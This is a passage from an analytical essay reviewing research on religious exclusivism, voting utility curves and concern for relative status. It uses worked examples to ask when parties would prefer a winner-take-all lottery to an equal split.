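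### The only acceptable religion

A third question has the widest coverage and is the easiest to misread. Respondents say whether they strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree that the only acceptable religion is their own. Interviewers have asked this in dozens of countries, and the World Values Survey's *The only acceptable religion is my religion* (2024) gives the Moroccan answers. The table shows the answers from seven countries in the survey's seventh wave, which began in 2017. The percentages are unweighted and include people who gave no answer, and the totals were rounded separately.

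| Country and year | Strongly agree | Agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco, 2021 | 61% | 30% | 90% |
| Philippines, 2019 | 22% | 40% | 62% |
| Bolivia, 2017 | 9% | 49% | 57% |
| Ecuador, 2018 | 19% | 26% | 46% |
| Ukraine, 2020 | 9% | 22% | 31% |
| Chile, 2018 | 4% | 17% | 21% |
| Germany, 2017–18 | 4% | 6% | 10% |

The word "acceptable" can mean acceptable to God, acceptable for oneself and one's children, or acceptable in one's country. Only the last meaning comes close to wanting to impose a religion. Many people who believe theirs is the only true faith would not impose it, because they think forced faith is worthless or because, like the Amish, they seldom seek converts.

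Tausch (2017), in *Are practicing Catholics more tolerant of other religions than the rest of the world?*, used the previous wave of the survey to calculate how strongly people in each country agreed that theirs was the only acceptable religion. On a scale from 1 for strong agreement to 4 for strong disagreement, national averages run from 1.09 in Qatar to 3.53 in Sweden. Turkey's average was 1.78, so at least 61% of those who answered must have agreed, since anyone who agrees scores at least 1 and anyone who disagrees scores at least 3. At about the same time, only 12% of Turkish Muslims told Pew that they wanted sharia as official law. So about half of Turks, if not more, thought theirs was the only acceptable religion but did not want the state to enforce its law.

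Agreement was also high in Georgia (1.66) and Armenia (1.77), which are mainly Christian and had averages as low as Turkey's. Low agreement does not guarantee tolerance. China's average was 3.34, close to Sweden's, although the Chinese state tightly controls religious life. Someone who wants a single secular order for all of humanity could strongly disagree with the statement because they prefer no religion. Responses to the statement therefore cannot give an upper limit on how common totalizing values are in general, although responses to Pew's follow-up question can give one for support for one kind of religious law in one country.

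### Politicians and voters far from their ideal

Secular visions need a different kind of evidence. Political scientists have tried to infer from votes how much people lose as policy moves away from what they want. In the standard model, every legislator and proposal has a position on a line, usually from left to right, and a legislator tends to vote for whichever outcome is nearer. Researchers must also assume how the loss grows with distance. On a quadratic curve, each step away from the ideal adds more loss than the one before. On a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, the loss grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off because everything far away is about equally bad.

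Carroll, Lewis, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting*, fitted a mixture of the two curves to many sets of legislative votes and let the votes determine the proportions. The result was almost exactly the bell curve. If d is the distance from a legislator's ideal, measured in widths of the bell, her utility is

u(d) = exp(−d²/2)

This utility function is concave within one width of the ideal point and convex beyond it. Suppose two legislators whose ideals are D widths apart can either adopt the policy halfway between them or toss a coin to decide whose ideal becomes law. At D = 1, the midpoint is worth 0.88 to each and the coin toss 0.80. At D = 2, the midpoint is worth 0.61 and the coin toss 0.57. At D = 3, the midpoint is worth 0.32 and the coin toss 0.51, so both would rather toss the coin. Their preference switches at about D = 2.2. With quadratic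 losses, they would choose the midpoint at any distance.

The two curves make different predictions about a legislator who is far from both options. On the bell curve she hardly cares which one passes, so her votes are erratic, while on the quadratic curve she cares a great deal and votes predictably. The data favour the first prediction, which is evidence that distant options seem much alike to her. The votes are not choices between gambles, so they are weaker evidence that distant opponents would stake their whole programme on a coin toss while moderate ones would compromise.

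Adopting a midpoint policy is also different from dividing the country between two factions, which lets each live under its own ideal law. A legislator who thinks a half-hearted version of her policy is nearly worthless may still be delighted to have the full version in half the country. Her utility can be convex over policies far from her ideal even if it is concave over the share of the country that adopts her ideal.

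Kamada and Kojima (2014), in *Voter Preferences, Polarization, and Electoral Policies*, suggest that voters' utility is concave on economic policy but may be convex on moral or religious questions. In their model, two candidates competing for polarized voters take different positions only if the voters' utility is sufficiently convex. In a campaign with several issues, the candidates converge on the concave ones and diverge on the convex ones. Voters with concave utility heavily punish a candidate for being far from them, so both candidates move to the middle, while voters with convex utility reward a candidate mainly for being close to their ideal. The model doesn't establish that convex voters exist, and parties may also diverge over moral questions because activists, donors and primary voters pull them apart.

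### People who refuse to compromise

Ryan (2017), in *No Compromise*, measured how strongly people's political attitudes rested on moral conviction and how they responded to compromise. Across three studies, people with more moralized attitudes were more opposed to compromises, more inclined to punish politicians who made them, and more willing to give up material gains. This held for economic issues as well as social ones, so the distinction Kamada and Kojima draw between moral and economic policy may depend on the person rather than the issue, since some voters may see a tax rate as a matter of justice and others as a matter of cost.

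Ryan's explanation is that moral conviction shifts people from maximising gains to following rules. If so, opposition to compromise is poor evidence of convexity. Someone who believes that signing a bad law is wrong may also believe that it is wrong to enter a lottery that could give her opponents everything. Convex maximisers would refuse the compromise but accept the lottery, so a survey would have to offer both options to distinguish them from rule-followers.

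The people who negotiate political settlements are seldom typical members of the public. In *Rejecting Compromise* (2020), Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong studied American legislators who turn down proposals that would move policy in the direction they want. If the choice really is between the proposal and the status quo, preferences over policy alone can't explain this, because even an all-or-nothing legislator would be indifferent between the two. They argue that legislators fear punishment from voters in primary elections, and they propose moving negotiations out of the public eye. That would do little if the legislators themselves saw no value in partial success. However, Carroll and colleagues found that legislators at the extremes respond more strongly to changes in policy than those near the centre do.

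Committed believers are also more likely than the average respondent to hold these views. In India, 27% of people who pray daily are religious nationalists, compared with 17% of those who pray less often. Pew Research Center reports that in the older survey, Russian Muslims who prayed several times a day were 37 percentage points more likely than others to want official sharia in the country's Muslim republics. Movements draw their activists and leaders disproportionately from such people, so national averages may understate how much a movement's negotiators will demand. Daily prayer is only a rough proxy for activism, though, and nearly three-quarters of Indians who pray daily are not religious nationalists.

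Who counts as a principal also matters. If the Muslims of each country sent one delegate to a negotiation, bound by majority opinion, Egypt's delegate would demand religious law for every citizen on behalf of Egyptian Muslims, including the 45% who had not asked for it. Pakistan's delegate would not, and the 29% of Pakistani Muslims who wanted it would go unrepresented.

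## When concern for relative standing favours a gamble over an equal split

The wish to be the richest family in town is a positional value. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for things that stay scarce however rich a society becomes, such as a seat on the board or a cottage with no other cottages in view. In the 1980s the economist Robert Frank used it for anything whose value depends heavily on how it compares with what other people own. A good suit for a job interview is positional in Frank's sense, even though factories can make as many as people want, because its purpose is to look better than the other candidates' suits.

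Caring about relative standing does not by itself make a person's utility function convex. Even though not everybody can come first, people who care about standing need not prefer a gamble on everything to an equal split.

### Why standing alone produces a tie

Suppose two principals divide everything between them, and each cares only about the gap between their own share and the other's. A principal with share s has a standing of s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, which is 0 for half of everything, 1 for the whole and −1 for nothing. A coin toss for the whole therefore has an average value of 0, the same as an equal split. If 100 principals each compare themselves with the average of the others, the winner of a lottery for the whole gets 1 and each loser gets −1/99, so the average is again 0. The lottery and the equal split have the same average value because one person's gain in standing is always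 matched by other people's losses.

A principal who cares only about relative standing has a linear value, like the maximisers of paperclips and staples, but has fewer reasons to settle. In Fearon's example, two people fight over $100 and the fight costs each of them $20. The winner ends up with $80 and the loser is down $20, so the gap between them is $100, the same as if fighting were free. If they care only about that gap, they lose nothing by fighting.

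Hardly anyone cares only about relative standing. If both principals also get some ordinary, concave value from their own share, this breaks the tie in favour of the split. Even with equal shares, they may still compete for position. *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, a game-theoretic study of people who care about their rank in the consumption of one visible good, concludes that everybody spends an inefficiently large amount on it. The principals might likewise waste much of their shares trying to outdo each other, and would do better to agree to limit such spending.

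The tie also depends on measuring standing as the difference between shares. Suppose a principal instead cares about her share divided by her rival's. An even split is worth 1 to her, a share of 90% is worth 9, and a share of 10% is worth 0.11. A coin toss between the last two is worth about 4.6 on average, so she would strongly prefer it to the even split. Dividing her share by the average share doesn't have this effect, because the average of a fixed total is fixed.

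### The premium for being outright first

A prize for being the sole leader can also make a gamble attractive. Suppose sole first place is worth 1, second place 0 and a tie v. A coin toss for everything is worth 1/2 to each of two principals, so an equal split, which leaves them tied, is better only if v is greater than 1/2. At the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, the high jumpers Mutaz Barshim and Gianmarco Tamberi were level after hours of competition and agreed to share the gold medal instead of holding a jump-off. If each thought he had an even chance of winning, he apparently valued a shared gold more than a coin toss between sole gold and silver, though their friendship and tiredness may also have influenced the decision.

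If n equal principals each value sole first place at 1 and losing at 0, the lottery is worth 1/n to each, so an equal split is better if v, the value of a tie, is greater than 1/n. Among 100 principals, a tie need only be worth more than 0.01, but a tie with 99 others may not feel much like first place. If the value of first place is divided equally among those who share it, v is exactly 1/n and the principals are indifferent again.

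How people count ties matters in the same way for people who care about more than first place. The table shows what an equal split and a winner-take-all lottery are worth to one of 100 principals under different ways of counting ties.

| What she counts | Equal split | Lottery for everything | Which she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People below her, minus people above her | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| People below her | 0 | 0.99 | The lottery |
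| People above her, as a loss | 0 | −0.99 | The split |
| Whether she is the sole leader | 0 | 0.01 | The lottery |
| Whether nobody is above her | 1 | 0.01 | The split |

A person who enjoys looking down on others has a reason to gamble, while a person who hates being looked down on has a reason not to, though both would say, if asked, that they care about their position in society.

Even a principal who cares only about having more than anyone else is far easier to satisfy than one with an all-or-nothing value, because she needs much less than the whole. If she is the only such person among 100, she can have 2% while the others get just under 0.99% each.

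Two people who each want to be ahead of the other can't both succeed, but they can decide who leads without gambling everything. Suppose each values a share s at √s, plus a bonus b for having the larger share. An equal split is worth about 0.71 to each, and a coin toss for everything is worth 0.5 + b/2, so the toss is better if b is more than about 0.41. But a coin toss for who gets 51% and who gets 49% is worth almost exactly 0.71 + b/2. That is better than the toss for everything whatever the size of b, and better than the equal split unless b is tiny.

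### Why the same people insure and gamble

Economists came to connect status with risk by asking why the same person would buy both insurance and lottery tickets. A homeowner who buys fire insurance pays a small sum to avoid a small chance of a large loss, and when she buys a lottery ticket, she pays a small sum for a small chance of a large gain. If each extra pound is worth less to her than the one before, the insurance makes sense but the ticket doesn't.

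Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage tried to explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets in a 1948 article. Schilirò (2017), in *Economics versus psychology. Risk, uncertainty and the expected utility theory*, lists the observations they started from: people prefer a larger certain income to a smaller one; people on low incomes buy insurance, buy lottery tickets and in many cases buy both; and lotteries usually have more than one prize. Friedman and Savage assumed that people maximise expected utility, and to fit these observations they proposed a utility curve that is concave at low incomes, convex over a middle range and concave again at high incomes. A household near the top of the lower concave range insures its house because a fire would be a disaster, and buys a ticket because a win could carry it across the convex range. The upper concave range explains why lotteries have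 several prizes, since beyond a certain size a bigger prize adds little utility.

Pryor (1976), in *The Friedman-Savage Utility Function in Cross-cultural Perspective*, quotes Friedman and Savage as suggesting that the two concave ranges correspond to different social classes and the convex middle range to moving between them. Each extra unit of income is worth less than the last if the family stays in the same class, but more than the last if it takes the family into a higher class. On this account, having half the money needed to join the gentry is worth much less than half as much as joining.

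Pryor tested the idea on sixty precapitalist societies, grading each on how much gambling it had and, on a five-point scale, how unequal it was. More unequal societies had more gambling, even after he controlled for the use of money, reliance on nomadic herding and location in North America. However, Pryor did all the grading himself, and gambling may cause inequality as well as result from it.

Harry Markowitz pointed out in 1952 that the curve implies that the richest people never gamble, and he argued for measuring utility relative to the wealth a person is used to. The curve also ties the convex range to particular sums of money. If everyone's income tripled, a household just below that range might move above it and stop buying lottery tickets, although its place in society would not have changed.

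### Rank and crowding

Robson (1990), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk*, a working paper he published as an article in 1992, derived the same kind of curve from a concern for rank. He assumed that everyone has the same utility function, that extra wealth is worth less and less in itself, and that people also care about the fraction of the population poorer than they are. In the simplest version,

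V(w) = u(w) + βF(w)

Here w is a person's wealth, u is the concave value of wealth itself, F(w) is the fraction of people with less, and β is the strength of the concern for rank. The curvature of V is u″(w) + βf′(w), where f(w) is the density of people at that level of wealth. The first term is negative because each extra unit of money adds less value. The second is positive wherever the density is rising, so that more people are slightly richer than a person than slightly poorer.

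Suppose 80 households are within £1,000 above a family's wealth and 50 are within £1,000 below. If the family stakes £1,000 on a fair coin toss, it will rise 80 places or fall 50, an average gain of 15 places. It will take the bet if those 15 places matter more to it than the diminishing value of money. In a society where most people are in the middle and few are at either end, the number of households at each level of wealth rises up to the most common level and falls after that. So the convex range, where families favour such bets, lies below the most common level if it exists at all, and it moves up when everyone gets richer. Robson notes that this fits data suggesting that poorer people spend a larger fraction of their wealth on lotteries.

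Robson's result that counts most against an equal split is that near-equality is unstable. If nearly everyone has almost the same wealth, the number of people at each level of wealth must rise very steeply somewhere, and people there can overtake many others by winning a small bet. A society with fewer people at each higher level of wealth can be stable, and Robson suggests feudal societies as an example.

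But people who are each tempted to bet do not necessarily want a lottery for everything. If the family gains 15 places on average, its neighbours together lose 15 places on average. Robson proved that if the starting distribution is efficient, in the sense that nobody can gain without someone else losing, bets of this kind reduce the total utility of the population. He proposed taxes and subsidies on bets to correct this. The taxes would tend to fall on the poor and the subsidies would tend to go to the rich.

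The same reasoning applies to a group deciding between a split and a lottery. Take 100 principals with k = 1/2 for their own share, and suppose that chance decides the order among people with equal shares. (Robson assumes that even people with equal wealth have different ranks.) In advance, an equal split is worth 0.1 + β/2 to each principal, and a lottery in which the winner takes everything is worth 0.01 + β/2. Rank adds the same amount to both, however strongly people care about it. After the split, each might want to place side bets, but they would all have reason to agree beforehand on a rule against them.

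### When status makes money worth more

That calculation assumes that people value rank and wealth separately. *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status* (Becker, Murphy and Werning, 2003) assumes that high status also makes consumption more valuable, for example by giving access to clubs and friends that are expensive to keep up with. It also assumes that people have identical preferences, that consumption has diminishing value at any given level of status, that the supply of high positions is fixed and that fair lotteries are available.

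Suppose two people have 100 units of consumption and one high position between them. Consumption c is worth √c to the person without the position and 2√c to the person with it. The table shows some possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Consumption, with and without the position | Utility, with and without | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holder pays the other until both are equally happy | 20 and 80 | 8.9 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
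| Equal consumption, and a toss for the position | 50 and 50 | 14.1 and 7.1 | 10.6 |
| A toss for the position and 80% of consumption | 80 and 20 | 17.9 and 4.5 | 11.2 |
| A toss for the position and everything | 100 and 0 | 20 and 0 | 10.0 |

Both people prefer the toss for everything to the arrangement that makes them equally happy. They do better still by tossing only for the position and dividing consumption equally, and best of all when the winner also gets 80% of consumption. The gain comes from giving more consumption to whoever can enjoy it most, but it shrinks if the winner gets more than 80%.

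In larger groups the leader's share may be modest. In one case that Becker and colleagues work out, utility is a power of consumption multiplied by a power of status. If utility is status times the square root of consumption, with status running from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, the person at the top consumes three times the average and the person in the middle three-quarters of it. Among 100 people, the leader would have about 3% of all consumption. Status would have to matter far more than this for the best lottery to come close to giving one person everything.

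Becker and colleagues prove that voluntary gambling leads from a wide range of starting distributions, including perfect equality, to the same unequal final distribution. They count starting a business or entering a risky profession as gambling. If people can buy status, either directly or through goods such as diamonds, a planner maximising total utility would choose the same final distribution. Redistributing income beforehand would then improve the prospects of the poor without making the final distribution more equal. If status follows from income rank, gambling still leads to a single final distribution, but it may be more or less equal than the planner would like, because each winner lowers other people's rank.

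These results depend on the assumption that status raises the value of consumption. If status only adds a separate satisfaction, people will still gamble for positions, but the best lottery gives winners and losers the same consumption. Becker and colleagues point out that consumption is unequal in every country, which is consistent with their assumption, but luck, inheritance and ability also make it unequal.

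*Status, Intertemporal Choice, and Risk‐Taking* (Ray and Robson, 2012) adds a concern for relative consumption to a model of economic growth. If investment has diminishing returns, families' wealth becomes more similar, and this crowding makes bets attractive again, so the economy settles into a steady state in which people keep taking risks. An agreement that settled everyone's position by a single draw might therefore face demands for another one a generation later.

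### Small ponds and the whole world

The size of the group people compare themselves with may matter more than the shape of their utility function. Frank's book *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) is named after the choice between being a big fish in a small pond and a small fish in a big one. His earlier article, *Interdependent Preferences and the Competitive Wage Structure*, shows by example that when workers care about relative income and can choose their coworkers, wages within a firm must differ less than the workers' output does. David Friedman's *Robert Frank, Status, and Income Redistribution* explains that a less productive worker raises the relative status of the others, which makes them cheaper to employ, and the firm pays him for it.

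Suppose one worker produces £60,000 a year and another £40,000. If the first would give up £5,000 to be the top earner in a firm and the second would accept £3,000 to be at the bottom, a transfer of £4,000 makes both better off than working among equals. Workers who hate being at the bottom can join a firm where everyone earns the same. A concern for standing can therefore create gains from trade, but only because people differ in how much they care about rank. In the earlier examples, standing was constant-sum because the principals could not choose whom to compare themselves with.

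Dividing people into separate communities gives them the same choice. If eight billion people compare themselves with everyone, only one of them can be first. If they live in communities of 150 and compare themselves only with their neighbours, more than 53 million can be first. Most would still not be first in their community, but people can also care about different things. If each community had 100 unrelated rankings, such as singing, chess and growing vegetables, nearly half its members could expect to lead at least one.

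Nozick made a similar argument about self-esteem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined a man in an isolated mountain village who can sink 15 out of 150 basketball jump shots, while everyone else can sink only one. The man thinks he is very good until Jerry West, a professional star, comes along. Nozick doubted that equalising people on one dimension would stop them from comparing themselves, since they might attach more importance to another. He thought a society could better avoid large differences in self-esteem if its members had no common view of which dimensions matter most.

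The village example also shows how fragile local standing is. The man's shooting did not get worse when West arrived, but his pride in it depended on not knowing, or not caring, how outsiders play. Communities that watch each other on television may find it hard to avoid such comparisons. Keeping communities separate also doesn't help people who care how their community ranks among others, as many do when their country competes in the Olympics.

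Someone who wants to stand above everyone in the world can't be satisfied locally, but how much of the world he needs depends on what kind of standing he wants. If he wants to be the richest, he needs only slightly more than the next richest person, and he and a rival with the same ambition can toss a coin for that small lead. If he wants the highest title, he may need almost nothing. The British monarch, for example, takes precedence over everyone else in the country but has very little power. If he wants everyone to obey him, his value is all-or-nothing, because he can't accept even one independent valley.

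## How much people care about relative standing

How strongly people care about relative standing determines how much income they would give up to rank higher. Whether they would gamble for a higher rank depends on the curvature of this concern, meaning whether they value a chance at the top place more than a guaranteed place in the middle. Researchers have measured the strength of the concern many times since the 1990s, but have rarely looked at its curvature.

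### Choosing to be ahead

Most of this research uses a method that Sara Solnick and David Hemenway introduced in *Is More Always Better?* (1998). They asked students, faculty and staff at an American university to choose between two imaginary societies with the same prices. In one, the respondent earned $50,000 a year and others earned $25,000. In the other, the respondent earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. On average, 48% preferred to earn less and be ahead, as Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001) report in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*

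The answers depended on the good. Only 20% preferred having one week of holiday when others had none over having two weeks when others had four. People cared most about being ahead in physical attractiveness, intelligence and praise from a supervisor. According to Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that summarises four such studies, a later survey by Solnick and Hemenway found that relative standing mattered least for goods such as health and safety. The post says the survey also found that people were more likely to choose being ahead for public goods, such as neighbourhood playgrounds, than for private ones, so people may also compare their community with others.

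Each choice puts a lower limit on how much a respondent cares. Researchers often describe this with a formula:

v = x / a^γ

Here x is a person's own income, a is the average income in their society and γ is the weight they put on relative standing. If γ = 0, only their own income matters, and if γ = 1, only its ratio to the average matters. At γ = 0.4, relative standing accounts for 40% of the value of a small raise. Someone who prefers $50,000 in the first society to $100,000 in the second must have a γ of at least 1/3.

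Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 adults in Germany similar questions. About 33% chose to be ahead of others in income rather than have more of it, 25% made the same choice for leisure, and 16% chose to have less debt than others. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose to be ahead than to have more. Obst (2025), in *Keeping Up by Working More*, asked 154 German students the same kind of question about the income of a future relative.

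| Survey | Ahead of others | Behind others | Income given up to be ahead | Lowest γ that fits the choice | Chose to be ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solnick and Hemenway | $50,000, others $25,000 | $100,000, others $200,000 | 50% | 0.33 | 48% |
| Behringer and colleagues (monthly) | €3,000, others €2,000 | €4,000, others €6,000 | 25% | 0.26 | 33% |
| Obst | €26,000, others €22,000 | €30,000, others €34,000 | 13% | 0.33 | 37% |

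The share who chose to be ahead did not rise as the price fell from half of a person's income to an eighth, partly because the cheaper choices also gave a smaller lead. Both German surveys also let people say they had no preference. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how many people would accept any particular price.

People might also choose the lower income for reasons other than standing, such as a belief that economic growth harms the environment. Behringer and colleagues checked this by asking respondents how often they compare themselves with others. Respondents who did so more often were more likely to choose the option that put them ahead of others, except when the choice was about debt. After the researchers accounted for other motives, this link held up for income but became insignificant for leisure.

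### An average that describes few people

Alpizar and colleagues tried to measure each person's γ, not just whether it exceeded some level. They asked 325 students at the University of Costa Rica to choose a society for an imaginary grandchild. In one society, the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month and the average was 360,000. The students compared it with seven versions of a poorer society, where the average was always 240,000 but the grandchild's income differed between versions. A student who preferred earning 288,000 in the poorer society, for example, had a γ of at least 0.1.

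The average γ was 0.45, so nearly half the value of a small raise came from its effect on relative income. But few students were close to the average: about 44% had a γ below 0.1, and 31% had a γ above 1. By the formula, a student with a γ above 1 would prefer 200,000 in the poorer society to 300,000 in the richer one. The grandchild would earn five-sixths of the average in either society, so even a student who cared only about that ratio would have no reason to give up a third of the income.

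Some of these students may have cared about the size of the gap, which is smaller in the poorer society. Alpizar and colleagues also suggest that some used a shortcut, such as always picking the society with the better relative position, or wanted to see themselves as people who do or don't care about status. They had already excluded 13.5% of the answers on income as inconsistent.

The typical student put a weight of between 0.5 and 0.75 on relative standing for cars and housing, and less than 0.25 for holidays and insurance. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007), in *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?*, found a similar ranking among about 335 randomly sampled Swedes. On average, relative standing mattered a lot for income and cars, less for car safety and perhaps not at all for leisure. Both results fit the idea that people compete over what others can see, although Alpizar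 and colleagues point out that a survey makes every good equally visible.

Obst's main experiment tested whether concern for standing makes people work more than they want to. Students imagined a relative who worked 35 hours a week for €26,000 a year and could either earn €4,000 more or work five hours less. 47% chose the money when half of the relative's peers would take the money and half the time off, so that the choice affected relative income. The share was 36% when the students chose for the relative and all the peers together, so that nobody could get ahead or fall behind.

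Standing therefore changed the decision of about one student in nine. The difference was 21 percentage points among students who had chosen to be ahead in the earlier question, and a statistically insignificant 7 points among the others. It was larger when the extra money was for clothing or children's education than when it was for cars, and it did not appear for jewellery. Students' ratings of how visible each kind of spending was did not predict the effect. The choices were hypothetical, the participants were students of social science education, and the overall difference became statistically insignificant when Obst controlled for characteristics such as age and living with parents.

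### Being rich and looking rich

A person may want to be richer than others or only to have others think so. *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025) separated these motives by asking people to choose between options. Each option gave the respondent's income and the country's average income, as is usual in such studies, but also what other people believed the respondent's income to be. Across five experiments, two of them on income, 4,934 Americans made over 23,000 choices.

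In Bottan and colleagues' preferred experiment, people would give up 0.164% of their income to lower the average income by 1%, and 0.259% to have others think them 1% richer. The researchers then estimated how much of the wish for a lower average came from wanting to be relatively rich and how much from wanting to look relatively rich. Their best estimate was that only looking rich mattered, with an upper limit of being relatively rich mattering 19.3% as much. If so, a principal who wants standing might accept a public honour in place of part of a share, and would get little satisfaction from a large share that nobody knew about.

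People again differed more than the averages suggest. While 58.6% preferred others to be poorer, 41.4% preferred them to be richer, perhaps because richer neighbours pay for better public services. About 31% would rather look poorer than they are, which could spare them envy, crime and requests for money. When the experiment was about university grades, people wanted others to have higher grades, but they would have given up almost a full point of their own average to have others think it was one point higher.

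These results depend on how Bottan and colleagues asked. In their preferred experiment, people guessed what most others would choose and won $2 for guessing correctly. The researchers meant this to make people less embarrassed about vain answers. When asked directly what they would choose, people preferred on average to look poorer than they were. The researchers think the guesses are more honest, because people project their own wishes onto others. But they also cite earlier research in which most people said they cared less about status than others did. If people think others are vainer than they are, the guesses exaggerate how much people care about looking rich.

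### Why so few people move somewhere poorer

The economist Bryan Caplan objects to all these surveys in *People Barely Care About Relative Income* (2025). He points out that anyone who wants to be richer than their neighbours can move to a poorer neighbourhood, state or country, but hardly anyone does so for that reason. People who move somewhere poorer usually do it for a job, family, love or cheaper housing, and moving somewhere richer is far more common. Caplan adds that if people wanted poor neighbours, developers would build cheap housing next to mansions and charge the rich extra to live there.

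Commenters on the essay made several replies:

- People compare themselves with their peers more than with whoever lives nearby. An American who moves to Manila does not start to think of owning a car as exotic wealth.
- Moving to a lower-status place can raise someone's local standing and lower their standing in the wider world, as when a student leaves an elite university to be top of a weak one.
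- Choosing weaker company on purpose can be humiliating. Someone who feels outmatched in debates with adults would not feel better for beating schoolchildren.
- Poorer places are often worse in other ways, so the lack of movers may only show that people dislike unsafe tap water.

Another commenter argued that people mainly want to avoid falling below what they grew up seeing as normal. Someone who has an old games console when all their friends have the latest one feels left out, and moving to a country where nobody can afford either would not help. Someone with this motive has little reason to gamble on ending up above others, because an equal split would leave nobody below the norm.

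Caplan's argument works better against a strong concern for standing than against a weak one. Bottan and colleagues' estimate implies that the average person would accept a pay cut of about 3.6% to live where the average income is 20% lower. The drawbacks of leaving a job and friends could easily outweigh that gain in standing, and many people would prefer richer neighbours anyway. If people put a weight of 0.45 on relative income, as the Costa Rican students did on average, they would accept a cut of about 9.5%, and one would expect more of them to move. In earlier research, Bottan and Perez-Truglia found that people were more likely to relocate to areas with lower average incomes, so the behaviour Caplan is looking for may exist but be too rare to notice without data.

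Even if Caplan is right about how strongly people care about relative standing, his argument does not show the curvature of their utility from it. Moving to a poorer town is certain to raise someone's local rank, so refusing to move is not turning down a gamble.

### The same answers but different gambles

Alpizar and colleagues note that their method identifies only the order in which people rank the options. Any utility function that preserves this order fits the answers equally well. Suppose Ann and Bea have the same γ, but Ann's utility is the square root of v and Bea's is the square of v. They would give the same answer to every question in these surveys, because the society with the higher v also has the higher square root and the higher square.

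But Ann and Bea would disagree about how to divide everything with one other person. Ann values shares with k = 1/2 and Bea with k = 2, so Ann would choose half and Bea would choose a coin toss for the whole. Each would make the same choice whether γ was 0.1 or 0.9, because dividing the total differently doesn't change the average share, and so doesn't change a^γ.

The survey answers cannot be used to distinguish Ann from Bea, partly because the societies being compared differ in total wealth. Respondents can accept a poorer society in exchange for a higher place in it, but principals who divide a fixed total cannot make that trade unless someone destroys part of the total. The strength of positional concern is therefore better evidence about how people view costly conflict than about how they view dividing a fixed total. If a fight destroyed a fifth of everyone's wealth, a survivor with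 γ = 0 would be 20% worse off, while a survivor with γ = 0.45 would be only about 12% worse off by the same measure.

### Rank and well-being in 109 countries

Another way to study how much people care about relative standing is to compare how satisfied they are at different ranks. In *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (2026), Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown analysed the answers of more than 90,000 people in 109 countries to the Gallup World Poll, an international survey. They report that in 80% of the countries, well-being was more closely associated with a person's income rank than with their income or with how far they were behind those above them.

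Within one country, income and income rank are almost impossible to separate because they rise together. The study therefore compared people across countries, since the same income can put someone near the top in a poor country and near the bottom in a rich one. After allowing for other differences, it found that people at the top of their country's ranking rated their lives about one point higher on a ten-point scale than people at the bottom, twice the difference associated with a college degree. Income had no clear association with these ratings apart from rank.

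This last result is less secure than it looks. The researchers had controlled for national characteristics such as health spending, which is one of the benefits of a high national income. When they left out these controls, absolute income mattered too. When they adjusted household incomes for household size, rank was no longer significantly associated with well-being. They suggest that people compare the incomes they can see, and few people adjust their neighbours' incomes for family size. The data also cannot show that rank causes well-being, because happier people may earn more.

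The strength of the link between rank and well-being varied a great deal between societies. The gap in well-being between the top and bottom of the ranking was 1.69 points in countries with the lowest civic engagement (a measure of volunteering, helping others and involvement in the community) and 0.34 points in those with the highest. It was 1.86 points in the most materialistic countries and 0.61 in the least. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the link is stronger in poorer countries. If civic life itself weakens the link, concern for standing could become much more or less common over time. But countries with active civic lives also differ from others in many other ways, which may explain the weaker link.

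In the article, well-being also appeared to rise in a straight line with rank. Moving from the 20th to the 30th percentile went with about the same gain as moving from the 70th to the 80th. If people choose as though each place were worth the same, rank gives them no reason to prefer a lottery to a split, or the reverse.

In 79 of 88 countries, the model that best fitted the latest data used only how many people earned more and how many earned less, not how much more or less they earned. Someone who cared only about rank would enjoy a narrow lead as much as owning everything. Some results suggested that being below others hurts more than being above them pleases, which would favour dividing resources, but these results were statistically insignificant in most countries and inconsistent from year to year.

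The link between rank and well-being was about half as strong among people who said they were most willing to take risks as among those who said they were least willing. However, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues excluded the top and bottom 5% of incomes from their comparison across countries, so these data would not show whether the very top place is worth far more than the one below it. The poll also covers no country in which one person owns everything and everyone else has nothing, which is how a winner-takes-all lottery would end.

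### First, last and in between

Gill, Kissová and colleagues (2015), in *First-place loving and last-place loathing*, used a laboratory experiment to study the effects of ranking at the top or bottom of a group. Groups of 17 people did the same task over several rounds for a flat wage, regardless of how hard they worked. After each round, people in some groups learned their rank. Because harder workers tend to rank higher, the researchers isolated the effect of rank by breaking ties at random and comparing people who had performed equally well but received different ranks.

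Coming first raised a person's effort in the next round by 21% relative to the average for people who learned their ranks, and coming last raised it by 13%. People ranked ninth or tenth put in over 10% less effort than that average, but still more than people who learned nothing about their rank. It made no difference whether the researchers announced the ranks publicly or privately.

Gill and colleagues attribute the pattern to pride in winning and a dislike of low rank. If people work hardest where gaining or losing a place matters most to them, then places matter most at the top and bottom of the ranking and least in the middle. The value of rank would then be concave in the lower half and convex in the upper half. Effort is only indirect evidence of this, since a win may make people work harder just by putting them in a good mood.

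If people also hate being last, they would have to value first place very highly to prefer a lottery for everything over an equal split. Suppose each person in a group of 17 assigns a value of 0 to their rank in an equal split, a positive value to coming first and a negative value to coming last. In a winner-takes-all lottery, one person comes first and the other sixteen tie. If those sixteen feel that they came last, the lottery is better than the split only if the pleasure of winning is more than sixteen times the pain of losing. If they feel that they came joint second, any premium for first place is enough. The effort figures of 21% and 13% are far from a ratio of sixteen to one, and no one in the experiment had to share last place.

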